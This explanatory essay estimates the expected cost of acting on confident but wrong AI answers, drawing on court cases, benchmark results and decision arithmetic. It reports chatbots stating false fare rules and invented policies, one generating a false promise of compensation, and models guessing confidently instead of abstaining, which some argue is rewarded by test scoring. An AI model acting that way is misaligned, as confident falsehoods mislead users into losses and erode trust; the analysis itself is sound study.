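# The expected cost of acting on confident but wrong AI answers over repeated use

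## What is a confident but wrong answer, and when does it cost anything?

A confident wrong answer is a false answer given without any sign of doubt, or with a high stated probability of being right. Chatbots, search summaries and coding assistants all produce them. Most of these tools run on large language models, programs that generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Their output can read just as smoothly when it is false as when it is true. Someone who uses such a tool every working day will act on many answers in a year, some of them false. The expected cost depends on how often the false answers sound certain, how often people act on them, and how much harm each mistake causes.

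A dispute over an air fare shows how acting on a wrong answer can lose someone money. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which the airline reduces after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue. In fact, the airline did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for C$845.38, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused. In February 2023 an employee conceded by email that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", but the airline still paid no refund, and Moffatt brought a small claim in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air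 Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02: C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

### From answer to loss

Moffatt received a wrong answer that sounded certain, acted on it, and then suffered a loss. But a wrong answer doesn't always sound certain, people don't always act on one that does, and acting on it doesn't always lead to a loss.

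An answer can be wrong without sounding certain. The chatbot could have got the rule wrong and added that customers should confirm it with an agent. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, show how easily these two properties separate. They put factual questions to two fairly small language models in about ten different wordings each, and sorted the questions that the models had got wrong. For 36% of these questions, the models gave a wrong answer under every wording and never expressed doubt; for 2%, they never got it right but expressed doubt at least once. Then the researchers added an instruction that invited the reply "I don't know". The 36% fell to 4% and the 2% rose to 32%. The new instruction supplied no knowledge. It only changed whether the lack of knowledge showed. (Most of the remaining errors were ones that some rewording put right.)

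A confident but wrong answer can also go unused. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule, so another customer might have followed the link and applied before flying. A person can also act on a wrong answer without losing anything. If the ordinary ticket had already been as cheap as the bereavement one, Moffatt would have been no worse off for believing the chatbot and buying the same seat.

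Courts also consider whether a false answer caused harm. In June 2025 a user in China, surnamed Liang, asked an AI system about a university. The system described a campus that did not exist and later generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) for the mistake. He sued, but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026 despite the promise. According to Sixth Tone, the court held that users must prove both that the developer was at fault and that the error caused actual harm. English judges would probably ask similar questions, according to The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026): whether the information was accurate, whether it was reasonable to rely on it, whether the business took reasonable care, and whether loss resulted.

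### Sounding certain

Stated confidence is how sure an answer sounds, whether in words ("it's definitely Tuesday", "maybe Tuesday") or as a number ("Tuesday, 70%"). A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so of a hundred answers given at 80%, about eighty should be right. A calibrated system still gives wrong answers, and a single mistake at 80% is not evidence of bad calibration, because about one in five answers at that level should be wrong.

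Moffatt's chatbot gave its answer without a confidence level or a hedge. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to plain statements like this. Each of 25 participants in the United States saw 106 trivia questions about the capitals of countries, chosen to be hard so that the participants' own knowledge would be of little use. They saw only the opening words of an AI system's reply to each question, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. Participants relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when the opening expressed certainty, and did the same when it was a plain phrase such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

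This was a small study, and nothing was at stake in this part of it. A person about to spend C$1,600 may well look more carefully. Still, the result supports Kim and colleagues' convention of counting a response as confident unless it explicitly expresses uncertainty. They chose it for practical reasons: language models write fluently almost all the time, so fluency doesn't distinguish confident responses from uncertain ones, and an unhedged error gives the reader no cue to check. Under this convention, a system that never hedges makes all its errors confidently, whatever its error rate.

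People interpret confidence displays differently. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of how chatbots might indicate whether their answers are factual, some participants treated stated confidence less as a measure of truth than as a guide to where to focus their checking, which is close to how an economist would use it.

### Hallucination and other errors

The word "hallucination" is more useful when it refers only to invented content, though many people use it for any false statement from a chatbot. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, separates the two in its own classification. It distinguishes fabrication, such as a name or an object with no basis in reality, from statements that contradict established knowledge, such as a misremembered fact or a confusion between two people.

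Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Kim and colleagues want it to mean any confident error, invented or not. They audited papers from five major conferences with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only four reported doing so in their own work. A figure for "hallucinations" may therefore include hedged errors, leave out ordinary mistakes, or do both.

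Liang's campus was invented, and so was a company policy that a support bot at Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, announced in April 2025. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that the bot told a developer each subscription now covered only one device, and that a co-founder had to explain publicly that no such policy existed. PYMNTS also calls the Air Canada policy "fabricated", but this is less clear because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A language model may have made up the rule, or an employee may have written it years earlier and forgotten it.

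Whether the AI invented something or got a detail of something real wrong made no financial difference to Moffatt, but it can affect how easily people catch the error. Anyone who searches for a campus that does not exist will find nothing, which is a warning. A false detail about a real discount looks right until someone reads the actual rule.

### Acting on the answer

Reliance means acting on an answer, as Moffatt did by buying the tickets. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behaviour from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone short of time may act on an answer without trusting it much. Over-reliance is acting on wrong answers, and under-reliance is rejecting right ones.

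A check is time or money spent finding out whether an answer is right before acting on it. It may take only a few minutes, as clicking the chatbot's link and reading the page would have. A fallback is what the user would do without the AI answer, such as phoning the airline and booking through an agent. It also takes time or money, and it has its own error rate. For a trivia question, looking up the answer is often both the check and the fallback.

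Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask about the size of the discount, and an agent quoted a bereavement fare of about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that the agent mentioned claiming the discount after travel, so talking to a knowledgeable person did not correct the error. The Civil Resolution Tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to follow the link to double-check one part of a company's website against another.

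Severity is the size of the loss when someone acts on a wrong answer. For Moffatt the tribunal put it at C$650.88, the gap between the fares paid and the bereavement fares with taxes and charges. (The decision's own line items give C$670.88. Two slips of C$10 in the addition explain the difference.)

Ground-truth feedback means learning, after acting, whether the answer was right. Moffatt got it when the airline turned down the claim, and the airline's written admission came 89 days after the first booking. Feedback comes much faster in laboratory studies. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with a simulated AI system and learned after every bet whether the system had been right. In ordinary life, feedback may never come. If the chatbot had made the opposite mistake and denied that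 any discount existed, Moffatt could have paid full fare and never found out.

### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

An answer can be right or wrong, and it can sound sure or unsure. Dhuliawala and colleagues use the four resulting combinations to describe what a user faces. The table assumes that the user acts on an answer that sounds sure and looks the matter up when the answer sounds unsure, and that looking it up gives the right answer.

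| | Sounds sure | Sounds unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The user acts, correctly. Cost: nothing. | The user looks up something that was already right. Cost: a needless check. |
| **Wrong** | The user acts on a falsehood. Cost: a wrong action and any loss that follows. | The user looks it up and finds the right answer. Cost: nothing beyond the fallback. |

Two of these combinations are failures of stated confidence, and they are not equally bad. A needless check usually wastes no more than the effort of looking something up, while the harm from a wrong action has no obvious limit. People interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* found a right answer with low confidence confusing but acceptable. They considered a wrong answer with high confidence a serious problem that would discourage them from using the system again.

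In a later part of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave participants one point for relying on the AI system when it was right and took one away when it was wrong. Looking the answer up earned zero either way, the same as playing without the AI system. A participant who looks the answer up because the AI system hedged therefore gets zero, and misses the point they could have won if the system was right. Only acting on a wrong answer leaves them worse off than having no AI system. Half the answers in this game were wrong, so a participant who relied on every answer would also end with zero and gain nothing from the system.

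The game overstates the value of falling back on looking things up, because a lookup in the game has no penalty and is always right. Outside the laboratory, looking things up takes time and sometimes gives a wrong answer too.

### Compared with what?

Moffatt's case shows that the cost of a wrong answer depends on what would have happened without it. The tribunal compared the fares paid with the bereavement fares, which makes sense if a correct answer would have led Moffatt to claim the discount before flying. But the tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. If Moffatt would have stayed home instead, the false answer cost the full price of both tickets, minus the value of the trip to someone whose grandmother had just died, which nobody estimated. If Moffatt would instead have asked a phone agent who made the same mistake, the chatbot's error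 added no cost.

The expected loss per answer is roughly the chance of acting on a wrong answer multiplied by the severity. This estimate also means little without the same figure for the fallback. If a chatbot errs less often than the phone line it replaces, customers as a whole may lose less than before, even though some still act on a wrong answer, as Moffatt did.

### Who acts, who is harmed, who pays

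Moffatt acted on the answer and bore the loss until a tribunal ordered the airline to pay, fifteen months after the first booking. Liang sued and recovered nothing. In other cases the answer harms someone other than the person who reads it. In May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich issued a temporary injunction against Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that the summaries had confidently tied two publishers to scams, apparently by mixing them up with other companies. A reader who believed this and bought a magazine elsewhere may have lost nothing, but the publishers were harmed. The court held Google directly liable, though the ruling is not yet final.

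A firm can also face costs from a wrong answer that does not bind it. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* points out that the firm may have to investigate the error, find out which other users received it and put right any harm. The error may also stay inside the firm. If a chatbot wrongly tells an employee that leave is unavailable, the employee loses the leave, and the employer may not notice until someone complains.

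The firm that runs the system may bear little or none of the cost, and may even profit for a while. Before the tribunal's order, Air Canada had collected C$616 more in base fares from Moffatt than it would have for two tickets at the bereavement rate.

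## How often are AI answers wrong while sounding certain?

To find out how often chatbots make mistakes like the one about the air fare, researchers ask a system many questions with known answers and count the errors. Their results vary widely. Grok 4, a model from xAI, got about 5% of its answers wrong in one test and about half wrong in another, but the tests asked different kinds of questions under different rules. Even within a single test, "error rate" can mean at least three things.

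### Three error rates

Suppose a system receives 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly, answers 20 wrongly, and abstains on the other 20 by saying it doesn't know. It has answered 20% of all questions wrongly, and 25% of the 80 answers it gave are wrong. Of the 40 questions it didn't get right, it answered 50% wrongly when it could have abstained.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calls this last figure the "hallucination rate". It measures how often a system gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't have the right one. It is easy to misread as the share of given answers that are wrong, which is half as large in this example. Someone deciding whether to act on an answer needs that share instead.

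*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced Artificial Analysis's test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard. The models work from memory, without search tools or documents. They are instructed to answer only if confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. Another model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as no attempt. The denominator of the hallucination rate includes partly correct replies as well as abstentions, though the short definition in the company's launch post (Artificial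 Analysis, 2025) doesn't mention the partly correct ones.

Leaving partly correct replies aside, two steps lead from the published figures to the ones a user needs:

- wrong share of all questions = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate
- wrong share of given answers = wrong share of all questions ÷ (accuracy + wrong share of all questions)

Accuracy here means the share of all questions answered correctly. The company also publishes a net score, which is accuracy minus the share of all questions answered incorrectly, so any two of these three figures give the third.

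The newest figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. It answered 90% of the questions in total, and 24% of those answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply an accuracy of about 59%, with 5% of all questions answered wrongly and 7% of given answers wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1, but it was much more likely to decline to answer when it didn't have the right answer.

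The available figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are slightly older. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% at the model's maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' earlier listing, *AA-Omniscience*, gave it a net score of 44 at a lower setting. Combining these figures gives an accuracy of about 63%, with 19% of all questions answered wrongly and 23% of given answers wrong, but this is only approximate because the settings differ. These results can't be compared directly with the October ones, because the benchmark's new version dropped questions that had become too easy and most models now score lower.

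| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of given answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59%* | 11% | 5%* | 7%* |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 69%* | 22%* | 24%* |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | 63%* | 51% | 19%* | 23%* |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | original | 39% | 81% | 49%* | 56%* |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | original | 16% | 26% | 22%* | 58%* |

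*Calculated from the published figures. Given answers are those graded right or wrong.

The hallucination rate can be misleading on its own. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, had a rate of 26%, less than a third of GPT-5's. Yet 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, about the same share as for GPT-5, because Haiku knew so little that even occasional guesses outnumbered its correct answers. (Counting partly correct replies as given answers would lower the 58% to 52% or less, since every model in the original test attempted at least 42% of the questions.) Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 each answered 22% of all questions wrongly, on their respective question sets. But about three in four of the answers Claude Fable 5.1 gave were right, compared with fewer than half of Haiku's.

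A model can also get a very low hallucination rate by hardly answering at all. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in the September listing, 1%. Its name suggests that it has only about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, so it can't have known many expert-level facts and must have declined almost every question. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. Its net score wasn't among the top three, which implies that it answered no more than about half of the questions correctly and abstained on most of the rest.

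Kim and colleagues separate hedged errors from unhedged ones, but all of these figures combine them. The graders count a reply as an abstention only if it gives no answer, so "possibly 28.0, but please check" would apparently count as wrong, just like a flat "28.0". The shares of wrong answers in the table are therefore upper limits on the rate of confident errors for these questions.

### When a system states its confidence

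Researchers can also study confident errors by asking a model to rate its confidence in each answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six leading models as financial analysts. He wrote a folder of fictional credit memos, committee minutes and company filings, then asked 41 questions, most of which needed facts from several documents. Each model could search the folder and had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files it had used. It answered every question three times with only the relevant documents present and three times with the whole folder.

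When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. When given the whole folder, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 answers, averaging 98.4%, and 81% of those were right. Answers given with about 98% confidence on average were therefore wrong nearly one time in five, while a calibrated system would have been wrong about one time in fifty. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was better calibrated. With only the relevant documents, its answers at 90% confidence or above averaged 94.5% confidence, and 95% of them were right. With the whole folder, its average confidence and accuracy on such answers differed by about five percentage points.

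Sánchez also looked at the wrong answers all six models gave when they had the whole folder. Of the 167 wrong answers with a confidence rating, the models rated 120 (72%) at 80 or above and only 15 below 50. No model abstained, but the required format asked for an answer and gave no credit for abstaining.

He warns that these results depend on the scoring. His automatic grader checked whether the reply contained the expected answer, and it marked some correct answers wrong because of how they were written, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants would change 46 answers from wrong to right, about 3% of all graded answers, which is too few on average to close a gap of 16 points. A broader, provisional rescoring lowered the share of wrong answers stated at 80 or above from 72% to about 50%. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Confident wrong answers were common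 under every scoring he tried, but their exact share is uncertain, and 41 questions would be a small sample even with perfect grading.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test that avoids the grading problem by using multiple-choice questions. Its 200 questions fall into four groups: spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Fifteen models answered each question three times and gave a probability that their answer was right.

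The researchers scored these probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where right counts as 1 and wrong as 0. Lower scores are better, and confident errors raise the score most: a right answer at 90% scores 0.01, while a wrong answer at 90% scores 0.81. Someone who guesses at random among four options and says 25% each time would average 0.1875, and five of the fifteen models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367, even though it got 55% of the questions right, because it often gave its wrong answers a probability of 80% or more.

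The researchers also gave the questions to a human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question. The volunteer got 70.5% right and scored 0.105, almost the same as the best models. The comparison includes only one person, but it suggests that on this sort of question, the confidence of the best models of early 2026 was about as good a guide to when they were guessing as a careful human's.

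The Brier score depends on both accuracy and calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 76% of the time. If it had given every answer a 76% probability of being right, it would have been perfectly calibrated but still scored 0.18. It did much better than that because it gave higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones, which helps people choose which answers to check.

These two abilities, choosing the right overall level of confidence and telling good answers from bad, did not go together in a study of mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unproved conjectures from geometric analysis. They asked it to choose only those it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The researchers removed 13, mostly because someone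 had already solved the problem or because the statement was faulty. For the remaining 87, the average stated probability was 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model produced nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving 50% every time.

The model's stated probabilities did contain some information. In a randomly chosen pair of one solved and one unsolved conjecture, the solved one had the higher probability about 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it put at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

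This study bears only indirectly on confident wrong answers. The model forecast its own success before it started, and it chose the problems itself, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. Its failures also didn't end in false proofs, since for 75 of the original 100 conjectures it made partial progress and claimed no solution. Trusting the forecasts would have wasted a mathematician's time and computing power without leading them to publish a false theorem.

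### Hard tests and everyday questions

Questions about the day's news are closer to everyday chatbot use than technical questions about, say, the heating value of coal coke. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 news questions between 9 and 22 February 2026. The questions came from BBC stories published the same day in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Each had five answer options, and the chatbots could search the web. Of the 12,600 answers, 88.1% were correct.

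The accuracy of each chatbot was:

- Gemini 3 Flash: 95.6%
- Grok 4: 95.0%
- Gemini 3 Pro: 93.7%
- Claude 4.5 Sonnet: 90.4%
- GPT-5: 85.0%
- GPT-4o mini: 69.0%

These figures describe an earlier generation of models, since all four companies have released newer ones and GPT-4o mini was already old at the time. Two of the models were also tested on the original AA-Omniscience, which allows a rough comparison. About half of the answers Grok 4 gave on that test were wrong, compared with 5% on the news questions. For GPT-5, the figures were 56% and 15%. Difficulty explains only part of the gap. The news questions came with five options and a search engine, and turning off search cut accuracy from 89–97% to 51–61%.

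The 88.1% accuracy on multiple-choice questions is too high for users who ask questions without giving answer options. On a single day in April, Suzgun and colleagues asked the same questions with and without the options. Accuracy was 86.9% with them and about 71% without them. Grok 4's accuracy fell by 13 points. If its February result had fallen by as much, its error rate on open questions would have been about 18% rather than 5%. However, about 9% of the answers marked wrong in February were correct but in a format the scoring program couldn't read, so the true error rate on the multiple-choice questions was closer to 11% than 12%.

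The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in some questions, as someone misremembering a story might. Models that were right on 88% to 96% of the unaltered questions were right on only 19% to 70% of the altered ones. The model that accepted the false detail most often did so 64% of the time.

The study did not measure the chatbots' stated confidence, but its results give some reason to think many of the errors looked trustworthy. More than 70% of the errors arose because the chatbot found nothing useful or found the wrong source. For example, a BBC story in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but models answered from English-language sources that said 10% to 12%. Such an answer links to a real page on the right subject. GPT-5 cited at least one source in 98% of its replies, more than all but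 one of the other chatbots, but ranked fifth of six in accuracy. Across the six chatbots, citing sources had no clear relation to accuracy.

### Why models guess

Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this explains why confident errors persist. Three of the four work at OpenAI.

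In the first stage of training, a language model learns from a vast body of text. Some facts in that text, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model will make errors about such facts even if the text contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

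A later stage of training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues think the tests developers care about discourage this. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gives partial credit, but may still rate "I don't know" below a decent answer that contains a false claim. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. Kalai and colleagues think a few special tests for hallucination can't outweigh this, so they want the mainstream tests to deduct points for wrong answers and to state in the instructions how confident a model should be before it answers.

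The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that test scoring shapes how models behave. Kalai and colleagues didn't train one model under each marking scheme and compare the two, so the size of the effect is unknown. Models might also guess confidently for other reasons. For example, the people who rate answers during training may prefer firm replies to hesitant ones, and new scoring rules for public tests would not change that.

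The results on AA-Omniscience fit the argument only loosely. The test deducts a point for each error and tells models to abstain when unsure, yet GPT-5 still gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get right. This could be a habit from training on other tests, as Kalai and colleagues would expect. An instruction at the moment of answering may also not be enough, although a similar one worked well on the two small models that Kim and colleagues studied. Artificial Analysis reports a more recent improvement, with the hallucination rate falling from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra without any loss of accuracy. If both models had got 63% of the questions right, that change alone would have cut wrong answers from about 34% of all questions to 19%. The test results don't show whether OpenAI achieved this by changing what it rewards in training.

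Deducting points for wrong answers can favor models that refuse to answer. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have a net score of zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they tested. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" is crude. It treats trivial slips and dangerous falsehoods alike, and has no category for an answer that is hedged or leaves out a doubtful detail.

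### Applying a benchmark rate to someone else's questions

Every rate in these studies is an average over a particular set of questions, so a user who asks different questions will get a different rate. In the news study, which gave each of its six languages equal weight, 12% of answers were wrong overall. The error rate was 21% in Hindi and 9% to 11% in the other languages. Someone who asks only in Hindi should therefore expect a much higher error rate than the overall figure, and someone who never asks in Hindi should expect a slightly lower one, about 10%.

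A user who knew the error rate for each kind of question could estimate their overall error rate by weighting each rate by how often they ask that kind. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot is right on 90% of well-formed questions and 50% of questions with a false premise. If one in five of a user's questions has a false premise, the overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%, or 18%. A benchmark made up only of well-formed questions would have given 10%. However, few people know how many of their own questions have a false premise.

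AA-Omniscience's error rates also need adjusting for how the models were tested. The models had no search engine, which most users now have, and this makes the error rates too high for everyday use. They were also told to abstain when unsure, which most users don't ask for, and this probably makes the rates too low. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their comparisons hold for other uses or for questions of a different difficulty. They also found that models from three different companies led in the six subject areas, so the best model depends on what someone wants to ask.

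People also choose which questions to ask an AI. An accountant who knows the common tax rules may ask a chatbot only about the obscure ones. The chatbot's error rate on those questions would then be higher than on tax questions in general, so a test that sampled tax questions evenly would understate how often the accountant gets a wrong answer, even if every question in the test were realistic.

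## How does an error rate become an expected loss per answer?

An accountant needs more than a chatbot's error rate on obscure tax questions to work out what its errors cost. The cost also depends on how much money a wrong answer loses, how much a check costs, how likely the check is to catch an error, and what the accountant would do without the chatbot. With this information, the accountant can calculate the expected cost of each option and pick the cheapest.

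An expected loss is an average over many answers. If one answer in twenty costs $400 and the others cost nothing, the expected loss is $20 per answer, although no single answer costs $20.

### Acting or checking

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, and L the severity. Someone who acts on the answer without checking it loses L with probability p, and otherwise loses nothing:

- cost of acting unchecked = pL

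A check costs c whether the answer turns out to be right or wrong. It catches a share d of the wrong answers, which is its detection rate, so a wrong answer still gets through with probability p(1 − d):

- cost of checking first = c + p(1 − d)L

Checking is cheaper when c + p(1 − d)L is less than pL, which simplifies to c < pdL. In other words, the check has to cost less than the loss it prevents on average. Dividing both sides by dL gives the error probability above which checking pays:

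- checking threshold = c/(dL)

A hypothetical firm's employees get 1,000 answers a year from an AI system. The system is confidently wrong 5% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer costs the firm $400. Checking an answer costs $5 in employee time and catches 80% of wrong answers. All of these figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

If employees act on every answer unchecked, the firm loses an average of 5% × $400 = $20 an answer. Checking every answer lowers that to $9, which is $5 for the check plus $4 for the 1% of answers that are still wrong afterward. The checking threshold is $5 ÷ (0.8 × $400), or 1.56%. The firm's 5% error rate is well above that, so if it can't tell which answers are more doubtful, it should check them all. The check would still break even if it cost $16, or if it caught only a quarter of the errors.

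If a wrong answer cost the firm $40 instead of $400, the threshold would rise to 15.6%, and the firm would then do better to accept an average loss of $2 per answer than to spend $5 avoiding part of it.

Jake Moffatt, who lost C$650.88, could have checked the chatbot's answer by reading the linked page. If reading it had taken C$5 worth of time and was certain to reveal the mistake, checking would have been worthwhile at any error rate above 0.77%, which includes a chatbot that was right 99% of the time. But to calculate that threshold, Moffatt would have needed to know in advance how much he could lose.

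### Compared with the fallback

The hypothetical firm loses $20 on average on each unchecked answer, but whether it should stop using the AI system also depends on what it would cost to get answers another way. Suppose employees would otherwise ask an outside consultant who charges $30 a question and is wrong 3% of the time, and whose mistakes also lose the firm $400 each. The consultant would then cost an average of $30 + 3% × $400 = $42 a question.

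| Option (hypothetical firm) | Price | Wrong answers acted on | Loss from errors | Total per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the AI answer unchecked | $0 | 5% | $20 | $20 |
| Check the AI answer first | $5 | 1% | $4 | $9 |
| Ask the consultant | $30 | 3% | $12 | $42 |

Even without checks, the AI system saves the firm $22 an answer compared with the consultant, although it is wrong more often. (These figures leave out the price of the system, which would add the same amount to the first two rows.) If employees under-relied on the system because they distrusted it, and took one question in ten at random to the consultant, the average cost without checks would rise from $20 to $22.20.

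Acting on the unchecked AI answer avoids the consultant's fee, but if mistakes are expensive enough, the losses outweigh that saving. At a severity of $1,500, acting unchecked and asking the consultant both have an expected cost of $75. Above that, the consultant is cheaper. The checked AI answer has a lower expected cost than the consultant at any severity, because its price and error rate are both lower.

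The firm's best option also changes with the error probability. Below 1.56%, the firm should act on the AI system's answers without checking them. Between 1.56% and 46%, it should check them first. Above 46%, the consultant is cheaper than checking.

That last figure is too favourable to the AI system, because the formula assumes that a check which finds a mistake also supplies the right answer. Suppose employees must instead refer every mistake they catch to the consultant, for another $42. Checking then costs $10.68 an answer instead of $9, the checking threshold rises slightly to 1.75%, and the point at which the consultant becomes cheaper falls from 46% to 33%. Checks can also reject right answers. If employees rejected one in twenty right answers and referred those questions to the consultant too, checking would cost about $12.70 an answer. It would still be the cheapest option at an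 error rate of 5%, so the simple formula leads to the right decision here even though it understates the cost.

A more serious mistake is to use the wrong average for L. Suppose half of the firm's questions are routine, with a 2% error rate and a severity of $100, and half are difficult, with an 8% error rate and a severity of $700. The average error rate is still 5% and the average severity is still $400, and multiplying them gives a loss of $20 an answer. The actual expected loss is $29, because the system makes more errors on the questions where errors cost more. If the routine questions had the higher error rate instead, it would be $11. L should be the average loss over the wrong answers that people act on, which a firm can't calculate from the average severity across all its questions.

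### When the system should abstain

The AI system can also make part of this choice by abstaining when it is unsure. Abstaining sends the user to the fallback, so the system should abstain when the fallback has a lower expected loss than using its answer.

Computer scientists call this a reject option. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the best-known version, Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. The rule applies to classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. It assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a smaller fixed loss to declining to answer. If the loss for declining is 0.2, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 80%. The confidence estimate only has to fall on the correct side of that threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets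 the loss for declining vary between questions, which is more realistic because some questions are much harder than others to answer another way.

For the hypothetical firm, declining costs $42 and a wrong answer costs $400, so the ratio of the two is 0.105. If employees never check answers, the system should answer only when it is more than 89.5% sure. If they always check, much less certain answers are still useful. An answer that is 80% likely to be right costs $21 with a check, half the cost of asking the consultant, so withholding it would cost the firm money. How sure the system should be before it answers therefore depends on what the user will do with the answer.

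The marking scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose follows the same rule. For a stated confidence target, t, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has a probability q of being right can then expect to score:

- q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

When q equals t, the expected score for answering is t − t, or zero. Answering scores better than abstaining when q is higher than t, and worse when q is lower. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The paper gives 2 for the 75% target, but its formula gives 3. The usual scheme doesn't penalize errors, so its target is zero, and it suits only a user for whom a wrong answer is no worse than no answer.

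The firm's costs determine the right penalty for a wrong answer. Compared with asking the consultant, a right answer saves $42 and a wrong answer loses an extra $358, which is 8.5 times as much, so the penalty is 8.5 points. A target of 89.5% gives the same penalty. Artificial Analysis deducts one point for each error in its AA-Omniscience test. That penalty suits a user whose fallback costs half as much as a wrong answer.

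This can greatly affect which model looks best. On the October version of that test, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score was only eight points higher than Claude Fable 5.1's. Suppose the firm asked equally hard questions, acted on every answer and took unanswered questions to the consultant. Ignoring partly correct replies, it would pay roughly $35 a question with Gemini 4 Carbon and $92 with Claude Fable 5.1, which is more than double the cost of sending every question to the consultant. Claude Fable 5.1 would cost more because the firm would act on over four times as many wrong answers. With a $5 check on every answer, the costs would fall to about $22 and $26, so a model's tendency to guess matters much less to a user with a cheap and effective check.

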